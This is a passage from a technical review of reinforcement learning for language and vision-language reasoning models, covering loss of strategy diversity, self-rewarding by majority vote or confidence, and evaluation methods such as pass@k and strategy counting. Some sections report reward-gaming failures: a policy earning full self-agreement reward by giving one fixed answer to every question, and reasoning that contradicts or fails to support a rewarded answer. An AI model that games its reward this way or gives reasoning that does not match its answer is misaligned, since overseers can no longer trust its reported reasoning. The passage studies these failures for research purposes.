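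The team trained both base models with GRPO and measured the diversity of ten responses per validation problem during training. Diversity dropped sharply within the first 20 steps. They conclude that the models settle on a few strategies before they have learned much.

### MUPO's separate groups

Tian and colleagues' remedy, Multi-Group Policy Optimization (MUPO), replaces GRPO's single comparison with several. The policy generates 15 responses to each problem. The algorithm uses their embeddings to sort them into three groups of at least three responses, ideally with one group for each strategy, and calculates advantages within each group.

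Suppose nine responses use algebra and six of them are right, three use a diagram and one is right, and the last three use elimination and all fail. Counting only correctness, the advantages are:

| | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with MUPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, algebra | +1.07 | +0.71 |
| Correct, diagram | +1.07 | +1.41 |
| Wrong, elimination | −0.94 | 0 |

MUPO gives the less common successful strategy a larger boost and doesn't penalise the one that hasn't worked yet. It also gives smaller groups extra weight so that the largest doesn't dominate. A correct response receives a bonus for its average distance from responses in the other groups. The bonus's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.1 during training, so that the policy explores early and concentrates on accuracy later.

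These are the results at 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage solved with one attempt and then with four:

| | Base model | Vision-R1 | MUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, average | 40.1 / 56.5 | 49.1 / 52.8 | 51.6 / 58.8 |
| MathVision | 23.2 / 41.6 | 28.2 / 32.9 | 31.3 / 39.7 |
| WeMath | 33.1 / 50.1 | 41.6 / 44.3 | 44.1 / 48.6 |
| Three general benchmarks, average | 58.0 / 71.5 | 63.3 / 66.1 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
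| HallusionBench | 50.0 / 65.6 | 55.4 / 59.0 | 57.5 / 63.6 |

On average, MUPO beat the base model with both one attempt and four. But with four attempts, the base model still did better on MathVision, WeMath and HallusionBench, so MUPO prevented only part of the loss.

Vision-R1 is an imperfect comparison because it used different training data. A cleaner test varied only the number of groups in MUPO. With one group, MUPO becomes ordinary GRPO, and accuracy averaged 51.9% over five benchmarks. The average rose to 55.4% with three groups and was 55.0% with five. These results support MUPO only on accuracy, because the test doesn't include results for repeated attempts.

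### How strong the evidence for lost strategies is

Base models usually needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake trained ones in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but only four in Tian and colleagues'. One reason may be that many visual benchmarks include multiple-choice questions. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Results from a few attempts can therefore still include lucky guesses, which help models with more varied answers more. The table's one-attempt and four-attempt figures also come from different sampling settings, and many of the competitors' one-attempt scores come from their own papers. But the pattern also appeared in a smaller comparison that used the same sampling temperature throughout.

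Embedding distance is only a rough measure of how much strategies differ. It can fall because responses adopt the same layout or stock phrases, which often happens early in reinforcement learning. This could explain part of the drop in the first 20 steps. Checking would require sorting the solutions by method, as Yu and colleagues did for text.

Tian and colleagues also found that sets of four responses with more diverse reasoning were more likely to contain a correct answer. They measured this correlation only in base models, so it doesn't show that trained models fail because they have lost diversity. Guessing could also explain part of the correlation, since more varied responses probably contain more different final answers.

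Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, provide more direct evidence that training reward can fail to reflect useful differences. They trained the 7B model on geometry problems. For half of each group of responses, they added random noise to the model's internal state just before it wrote the first word. The training reward followed nearly the same curve as with ordinary GRPO, but average accuracy on five other benchmarks was up to 1.5 percentage points higher. Most settings had only one training run, and they didn't measure how many strategies the final models used.

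### What carries over between text and images

The feedback loop described earlier affects both text and image models because both learn from their own samples. DRIFT, GARDO and MUPO each compare the outputs in a group with one another, which an ordinary reward doesn't do.

Some findings about right-or-wrong rewards don't transfer to image scores. Fan and colleagues found that dividing advantages by the standard deviation slowed collapse in their classifier, but leaving out that division helped with image scores. Images in a group often get almost the same score, so the division can turn meaningless differences into large advantages. In a run that rewarded legible text, removing the division raised diversity from 18.15 to 19.37.

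Diversity also serves a different purpose in image generation. A reasoning model can still solve a problem if it keeps only one reliable method, but an image generator that keeps only one good composition has lost most of the choice its users wanted. Some of a base image model's variety comes from mistakes, though, such as the wrong number of objects, and losing those is an improvement. Both Liu and colleagues and He and colleagues measured diversity over all images, including those that didn't match the prompt, so unlike the figures Karouzos and colleagues reported for text, theirs can't separate useful variety from errors.

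## When reward rises but the reasoning no longer supports the answer

A verifier needs a known answer or a set of tests, and many problems have neither. Some researchers therefore compute the reward from the model's own outputs, giving a higher reward when its answers agree with each other or when it is confident. This reward can rise without the model being right more often. Even when a verifier checks the answers, training can weaken the connections between the question, the reasoning and the answer.

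### A reward for self-agreement

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the algorithm treats the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is the share of solutions that give the most common answer.

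Suppose three problems have the correct answers 12, 45 and 7. With large groups, three policies would score as follows:

| Policy | Accuracy | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time on each problem | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Answers 7 to every problem | 0.33 | 1 |

The last policy's outputs don't depend on the question, but they still earn the maximum reward. Further training can't correct this, because every output in a group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

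*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Under this result, the model could still give different answers to different problems. Shafayat and colleagues expect it to give the same answer to every problem when that is easier to learn than solving them.

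*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence as the reward, measured as the negative of the output's average token entropy. Training then directly aims for the low entropy that ordinary RLVR produces as a side effect. This reward has the same weakness, because a model that writes one fixed text with complete certainty gets the highest possible score.

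### Gains without labels

Both rewards can nevertheless improve accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. To check whether the models were only learning to present answers properly, they also trained versions with a reward for correct formatting alone. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Confidence reward |
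|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 45.8 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

The confidence reward raised the average from 50.2% to 57.7%. The format reward and a random reward of 0 or 1 each raised it to 52.8%, so training can achieve about a third of the gain without any information about confidence.

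Except on GSM8K, the models were trained and tested on the same questions. This is a legitimate way to adapt a model to a fixed set of unlabelled questions, but it gives little evidence of how the model would do on new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate test problems, the confidence reward beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and by a wide margin only for Mistral.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward on three sets of maths problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its peak, its accuracy was about double the base model's. For two of the training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained with the true answers.

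*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation of how a model can learn from its own votes when many of them are wrong. Each update pools many problems, and in batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they push the shared weights in a common direction. Thirty equally strong pushes in the same direction add up to 30 times a single push, while thirty in unrelated directions add up to only about 5.5 times, because their sum grows with the square root of their number.

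In five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. The update from true answers kept its direction when Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the true rewards at random, but not when they reversed the same share by a single rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

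This comparison leaves out problems where the sampled outputs were all correct or all wrong, because true rewards give no update there. Majority votes can still reinforce a wrong answer on a problem the model never solves. Also, although the match held at each checkpoint tested, a model trained on true answers still finished ahead.

### From agreement to a single answer

On the third training set, DAPO's collection of about 17,000 problems, the performance of Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. When it fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. The model was now producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Training on the MATH problems also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

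Wilson and colleagues' account fits this pattern. Scattered errors cancel out, but when the model gives the same default answer to many problems, the errors are shared and don't cancel. Returning to the same problems can also let errors accumulate.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting helped only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general-purpose Qwen model improved for a while on science questions and then collapsed. A reward for self-certainty, which measures confidence differently from token entropy, led to collapse in every setting they tried. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw gains across model families, but warn that their method could fail catastrophically if a model is confidently wrong.

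The simplest precaution is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest choosing the stopping point with a small labelled validation set, so the method still needs some known correct answers. Another option is to make agreement harder to fake. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), votes on rephrased versions of a question stayed stable in three Qwen models whose performance fell sharply under ordinary majority voting.

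### Leaving the answer tokens out of the update

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tried to block the shortcut directly. In runs with majority voting, the KL divergence on the tokens of the final answer rose much faster than on the reasoning before it. Their method, outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), makes three changes:

1. The final answer helps determine the reward, but its tokens contribute nothing to the update. Only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer do.
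2. Each output earns the share of the group that agrees with it, in place of a reward of 0 or 1. If five of eight outputs give one answer and two give another, they earn 0.625 and 0.25.
3. The model reads pairs of its own solutions and writes a short answer after each pair. With eight solutions, this adds 56 votes without any new long solutions.

Average scores on nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, following instructions and general knowledge, came close to those from training on true answers:

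| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority voting, best checkpoint | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The mask matters most in long runs. OM-GRPO stayed stable over ten passes through the data, but removing the mask brought the collapse back. Ye and colleagues also tried giving the answer tokens part of their normal weight in the update. A quarter of the normal weight was safe, half led to a gradual decline, and three quarters led to a rapid collapse.

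OM-GRPO's mask doesn't change which policy earns the most reward. A model could still earn the full reward by writing reasoning that always leads to 7, though the mask makes this solution harder to reach. Ye and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself was becoming uniform and found no sign of it, but their main tests only covered models with up to 7 billion parameters.

OM-GRPO doesn't prevent the loss of coverage either. When Ye and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on the unlabelled test questions, the model's accuracy on AMC problems rose from 22.4% to 42.0%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 63.9% to 57.8%. With majority voting instead of OM-GRPO, that share fell to 55.4%.

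### Varied reasoning that ignores the question

Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text, so its token entropy was high even though its answers no longer depended on the problem. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious version of this failure in agents, which are models that act over several turns in an environment such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In what they call template collapse, the agents' reasoning stayed fluent and varied but came to depend little on the situation.

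They explain it with a standard identity from information theory. Let X be the question (for an agent, everything it has seen so far) and Z the reasoning. Then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all questions. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which question it came from. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the question is fixed, which is what entropy monitoring tracks.

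For four equally likely questions, with every line of reasoning on a question equally likely, the quantities could be:

| Reasoning | Total variety | Dependence on the question | Variety within a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specific lines of reasoning per question | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| The same eight templates for every question | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| One specific line of reasoning per question | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
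| One template for every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model moved from the first row to the second, entropy within a question would triple, but the reasoning would no longer depend on the question at all. The third row would score worse on an entropy monitor than the second, although its reasoning still depends on the question.

### Matching reasoning to its question

Nobody can calculate I(X; Z) exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the outputs of a training batch. For each piece of reasoning, they compute the probability that the model would write it in response to each question in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the question, the probability should usually be highest for the question that prompted it.

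Retrieval accuracy is the share of cases in which the reasoning is most probable under the question that produced it. With eight questions, it would be about 12.5% if the reasoning contained no clue to its source. A second estimate takes the log-probability of the reasoning under the true question and subtracts the log of its average probability over all the questions. The difference is zero if the reasoning is equally likely under every question, and ln 8, or about 2.08, if only the true question could have produced it. Wang and colleagues divide this difference by the length of the text, then rescale it to make it steadier during training.

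In unfiltered training, retrieval accuracy fell before task success did, while entropy within a question stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. For entropy, the correlation was between −0.11 and −0.14.

A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and individual runs can contradict it. In one set of Sokoban experiments, selecting prompts by output length gave a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 but a success rate of 16%. A run with a different selection rule had a retrieval accuracy of 0.36 and a success rate of 45%. Reasoning can also be matched to its question just because it repeats details from it, so retrieval accuracy measures whether the reasoning depends on the question but not whether it is sound.

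### Weak rewards and the updates that remain

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a poor ratio of signal to noise in the updates. The steps are:

1. If all outputs for a prompt earn nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero.
2. The part of the update that comes from the reward is therefore small. Its size is at most a constant times the square root of the reward variance for that prompt.
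3. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so their part of the update stays about the same size.
4. On prompts with little reward variance, these two terms dominate. Wang and colleagues argue that they push all reasoning in the same general direction and gradually erase what was specific to each question.

They measured the second and third steps by sorting prompts into six groups by reward variance. The part of the update that comes from the reward grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the other part stayed flat. The limit in the second step doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. That division can magnify noise on low-variance prompts, as it did with image scores.

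The last step is less convincing, at least for the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning normally depends on the question. In the paper's plots, runs that relied on KL or entropy regularisation kept their mutual-information scores stable, while the scores of the unfiltered baseline fell.

The evidence that low-variance prompts do harm is stronger. Wang and colleagues trained four Sokoban agents, each using only one quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance:

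| Prompts used | Success rate | Retrieval accuracy | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The best and worst agents for retrieval had similar entropy, so entropy alone would not have told them apart.

### Filtering prompts by reward variance

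The remedy is to drop low-variance prompts before each update. The algorithm ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the batch's total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, it keeps only the first three, which account for 15 of the total 16. In one Sokoban comparison, the filter kept 3.2 of every eight prompts on average.

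These are the peak success rates of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, without and then with the filter:

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake (navigation) | MetaMathQA (mathematics) | Countdown (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
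| Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

The average gain is 6.9 points for PPO, 2.9 for DAPO, 2.4 for GRPO and 0.8 for Dr. GRPO. (The paper lists 3.7 for GRPO, but its four task results average 2.4.) For PPO and GRPO, most of the improvement comes from Sokoban. That gain is uncertain, because it ranged from about 3 to 20 points in other Sokoban experiments with the same model and filter setting. The filter also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41%.

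Filtering prompts by reward variance works best when some prompts have much higher variance than others. In the FrozenLake runs with GRPO, the variances were similar, so the filter mostly discarded useful data. The filter also lost its advantage when Wang and colleagues made 80% or more of the environment's moves random, because the variance then came mainly from luck.

For a right-or-wrong reward, variance is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails. The filter therefore drops problems with no successes, the ones that improved coverage most in Chen and colleagues' overtraining study. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration, but don't report coverage.

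### Reasoning that contradicts its answer

Reasoning can depend on the question and still fail to support the answer. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, give an example in which a vision-language model derives X = −11 and then writes 10 as its final answer. If 10 is correct, the verifier gives full reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with ordinary RLVR and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A language model acting as judge worked out the conclusion that the reasoning implied and compared it with the final answer. This gave two measures:

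- The inconsistency rate is the share of all responses in which the reasoning and the answer disagree.
- The correct-but-inconsistent rate counts only those in which the answer is also correct, again as a share of all responses.

The inconsistency rate rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The correct-but-inconsistent rate rose from 2% to 6% over the whole run, so by the end about 13% of all responses were both wrong and inconsistent. Inconsistency was more common among wrong answers (about 28%) than among correct ones (about 11%).

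Jia and colleagues subtract the correct-but-inconsistent rate from ordinary accuracy to get what they call reliability-conditioned accuracy. RLVR raised ordinary accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but reliability-conditioned accuracy only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the net gain therefore consisted of correct answers that the written reasoning didn't support. A 3-billion-parameter model started with a higher correct-but-inconsistent rate, which also rose during training.

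### Ranking the correct solutions

Jia and colleagues' remedy keeps the verifier but adds a comparison among correct responses. For each problem, a judge model reads all the correct responses together and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If there are K correct responses, each one scores

s = (number ranked lower + ½ · number tied) / (K − 1)

The algorithm then subtracts the average score, so this groupwise ranking reward only redistributes reward among the correct responses. If the judge ranks A first, ties B and C for second, and ranks D last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. Subtracting that average and adding the verifier's reward of 1 gives 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong responses earn 0, so even the lowest-ranked correct response earns more than a wrong one.

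Jia and colleagues compared this method with two others that score each response separately. One uses a process reward model to score every step of the reasoning, and the other uses a judge model to give an overall score.

| | Accuracy | Reliability-conditioned accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 47.3 | 1.7 |
| RLVR | 53.6 | 47.4 | 6.2 |
| With a process reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 | 2.3 |
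| With separate judge scores | 53.8 | 52.3 | 1.5 |
| With groupwise ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 | 1.2 |

Groupwise ranking also gave more stable rewards. When the judge assessed the same responses four times, the variance of the rewards was 0.016 with groupwise ranking and 0.026 with separate scores.

The judge that ranked the responses had no access to the images, so it could assess whether an argument was coherent but not whether the model had read a diagram correctly. A language model also judged the final results, so part of the improvement may reflect what judge models tend to score highly.

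### After the training reward levels off

Rahman and colleagues studied how much a model keeps learning after it has mastered its training problems. They trained models with GRPO on as few as eight problems and defined saturation as the first step at which the training reward reached 99% of its maximum.

When trained on eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate its training reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points over those steps and by at most 1.5 points in the rest of the run. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps, so it would have looked like the faster learner from the training reward alone, but it gained only 10.8 points and then improved no further.

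Wrong labels also affected the two models differently. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama's test results suffered once half were wrong. Llama's training reward hardly changed, which suggests it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

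Early saturation may occur because the model has stopped trying different approaches. To test this, Rahman and colleagues had a judge model group the responses to each training problem by meaning and measured the variety across the groups. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, yet Llama generalised worse.

The researchers call a response faithful if its reasoning contains what is needed to justify the answer and is consistent with it. On the maths problems, a much smaller share of Llama's correct responses were faithful. Llama's advantage in diversity disappeared when the researchers measured diversity only among faithful responses. In all three subject areas, the model that generalised best also had the most varied faithful reasoning.

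Neither component was enough by itself to distinguish the models. On science questions, nearly all their correct responses were faithful, so faithfulness alone couldn't tell them apart. On graph puzzles, Qwen and Llama had similar shares of faithful responses, but Qwen's were more varied.

These comparisons involve only a few models, which differ in much more than faithfulness, so Rahman and colleagues changed the training before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.2-3B base model on about 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. Training on the traces made the model's later reasoning more faithful, delayed saturation and led to larger gains, especially after additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The model trained only on final solutions mostly failed to improve, even after the same additional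 pretraining.

SFT on reasoning traces also removed most of the diversity in the Olmo 3 Think models. Evidently, this kind of training can narrow a model's outputs and still help it learn from rewards. But the traces also taught Llama to write longer solutions and may have taught it new methods, so the experiment doesn't prove that faithfulness itself caused the improvement.

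## How to check what lies behind a rising reward

When reward rises and token entropy falls, an evaluator needs to know which kind of variety the model has lost. Yu and colleagues propose a framework for this, reward-conditioned entropy allocation, that divides a policy's uncertainty about a problem into parts, some of which are worth keeping.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

The framework starts from the entropy of complete outputs, H(Y), rather than the average entropy of single tokens. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output. The verifier always gives the same output the same mark, so the entropy divides exactly into three terms:

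H(Y) = h(p) + (1 − p) · H(Y | failure) + p · H(Y | success)

The first term, h(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), is the uncertainty about whether the policy will succeed. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero for a policy that always succeeds or always fails. The other two terms measure the variety among failures and among successes. If Z is the strategy that a successful output uses, the variety among successes divides again:

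H(Y | success) = H(Z | success) + average over strategies of H(Y | Z, success)

H(Z | success) is the variety of strategies, and the last term is the variety of wording within a strategy. (Some successes contain flawed reasoning. The full framework puts those in a group of their own and counts strategies only among valid solutions.)

Suppose a base model is right 40% of the time, with four equally likely strategies, four equally likely wordings of each, and 60 equally likely mistakes. Two trained policies are both right 95% of the time and still make the same 60 mistakes:

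| | Base model | Trained: four strategies, one wording each | Trained: one strategy, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variety among failures | 2.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variety among valid strategies | 0.55 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Wording within a strategy | 0.55 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Total entropy | 4.24 | 1.72 | 1.72 |

The two trained policies have the same reward and the same total entropy, but the first has kept every strategy while the second has lost three. The strategy row rises for the first policy only because that policy is right more often. To separate breadth from accuracy, Yu and colleagues divide the effective number of strategies among a policy's valid solutions by the base model's number. This ratio, called strategy retention, is 100% for the first policy and 25% for the second.

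The trained models had higher token entropy in wrong outputs than in correct ones. This could be because wrong outputs come from harder problems, so Yu and colleagues also compared correct and wrong outputs for the same 40 to 57 questions per model. The difference remained in all 12 models, and the confidence interval excluded equal entropy in 10.

### Six training methods at two scales

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using six methods. Four of them, GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, have come up before. EP-GRPO adjusts advantages according to the policy's entropy, and GTPO limits the growth in entropy that comes from penalising confident outputs. In the table, accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks, with one answer per problem, and pass@64 is for MATH-500:

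| | 3B: accuracy | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: strategy retention | 7B: accuracy | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: strategy retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.1 | 92.8 | 100 | 19.5 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 31.7 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 33.4 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.7 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 28.6 | none | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 35.7 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
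| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 31.0 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 31.4 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Methods with higher entropy were not consistently more accurate. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy even though it ended with one of the lowest entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and had the highest accuracy at 7B but not at 3B. The accuracy ranking is uncertain, though, because four of the five benchmarks seem to have had only 30 or 40 problems each. Clip-Cov's lead over GRPO at 3B was a net five problems across those four benchmarks and eight of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

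GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of the training. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was only 2.8 points below GRPO's at 3B and 0.8 points below at 7B, but its pass@64 and strategy retention were the lowest at both scales. The loss of breadth that accompanied its very low entropy was therefore barely visible in first-attempt accuracy.

Methods that retained more strategies generally had higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 3B and 1.00 at 7B. But these correlations are based on only six data points at 3B and five at 7B, and many of the differences in pass@64 amount to a few problems. Without GTPO, the 3B correlation drops to about 0.67. Four of the 3B models solved slightly more problems than the base model within 64 attempts, despite having lost some breadth.

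The 7B Clip-Cov run failed between steps 3,600 and 4,000, when its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. (The paper's results table lists 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint.) The model's outputs grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a final boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every output was wrong, the rewards within most groups were identical, so the model had little to learn from and never recovered. Output length and the share of outputs with a boxed answer are easy to log, and either would have shown the problem.

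The study covers one model family and one training run per method. Yu and colleagues used a model to judge whether solutions were valid, and their strategy counts cover only some of the 200 problems set aside for them. They did not measure wording within a strategy, so their evidence does not cover the whole framework. They call the link between retention and pass@64 exploratory.

### A checking procedure

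An evaluator can build on this approach as follows:

1. Before training, set aside a fixed set of probe problems that the policy will never train on.
2. Sample the base model, the checkpoint where reinforcement learning begins, several early checkpoints and the final one, all under the same conditions.
3. Plot pass@1 and pass@k for the probe problems beside the training reward.
4. Count distinct valid strategies among equal numbers of correct solutions.
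5. Test whether each piece of reasoning can be matched to its question.
6. Audit the reasoning steps, especially in solutions with correct answers.
7. Compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.
8. Report the uncertainty of every difference.

Counting strategies and auditing steps are the more demanding checks, because they need people or a capable model as judge. The other checks need only known answers and computing time, though pass@k can take a lot of computing time when k is large.

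### Matching the conditions

Evaluators normally limit the number of tokens in an output, and an output that reaches the limit before answering counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the effect of answering before the limit more or less often.
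- Reliability is the effect of being right more or less often once finished.
- Reach is the score on problems that the starting model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. At the 4,000-token limit, on problems where training had improved both finishing and accuracy, the starting models scored 0.44 and the trained models 0.68. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang therefore recommends comparing models at or above the token limit used in training.

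Temperature also affects the comparison. In the Codex study, Chen and colleagues found that a 679-million-parameter model did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A single temperature can therefore favour one model at one value of k. A fairer test samples every checkpoint at several temperatures and also compares the checkpoints with each at its best setting.

### Estimating pass@k

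Suppose an evaluator draws n solutions to a problem and c are correct. The standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k solutions that contain no correct one. With 2 correct solutions out of 16, the estimate for pass@8 is

1 − C(14, 8) / C(16, 8) = 1 − 3,003 / 12,870 ≈ 0.77

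Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 0.66. On average, this shortcut gives too low a result, because an underestimate of p lowers the result more than an equal overestimate raises it. The combinatorial estimate is unbiased.

Estimating pass@k requires at least k samples per problem, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. With exactly k samples, each problem's estimate can only be 0 or 1, which makes it very noisy. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times k, so a stable pass@256 takes 512 to 1,024 solutions per problem from each checkpoint. Answers should also be hard to guess, since a lucky guess becomes more likely as k grows.

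### Counting valid strategies

Coverage can grow while the range of strategies shrinks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, trained two Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench and counted the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to each of 150 MATH problems:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Distinct approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
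| 3B, base → GRPO | 15.2 → 27.8 | 60.3 → 64.4 | 2.30 → 1.79 |
| 7B, base → GRPO | 19.1 → 37.1 | 66.5 → 71.7 | 1.96 → 1.76 |

The 150 problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the loss on entirely new problems could be different.

Lee and colleagues count two solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. They used GPT-5.2 as a judge to sort the solutions by approach. On 80 test pairs, the judge matched the human labels 85% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the pairs. On the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, the judge got only two wrong. Selecting suitable problems cost about $110, and sorting the solutions cost about $7 per policy.

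Many problems have only one practical approach, so they can't be used to detect a loss of strategies. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three approaches that a medium-sized model could carry out. Only 0.7% of GSM8K problems qualified, compared with 33% of MATH and 49% of OlympiadBench.

The comparison must also use the same number of correct solutions from each model. If a model uses one strategy for 90% of its correct solutions and another for 10%, four correct solutions will contain 1.34 strategies on average, and sixteen will contain 1.81. A model that is merely more accurate would therefore appear to have more strategies. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Illusion of Diversity* by comparing eight correct solutions per problem from each of two trained models, on 441 problems. They found 2.31 strategies per problem with GRPO and 2.68 with their own method,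 which rewards variety among correct outputs.

Fu and colleagues grouped solutions by embedding distance, using a threshold set with human labels. This takes less compute than using a judge model, but Lee and colleagues found that embedding distances are much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three than one from two. Lexical and semantic metrics can also move in opposite directions, as they did for the Olmo 3 stories.

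A metric's name can mislead too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) computes "semantic entropy" for maths problems by grouping solutions with the same final answer, so the metric is a form of answer entropy and doesn't count strategies.

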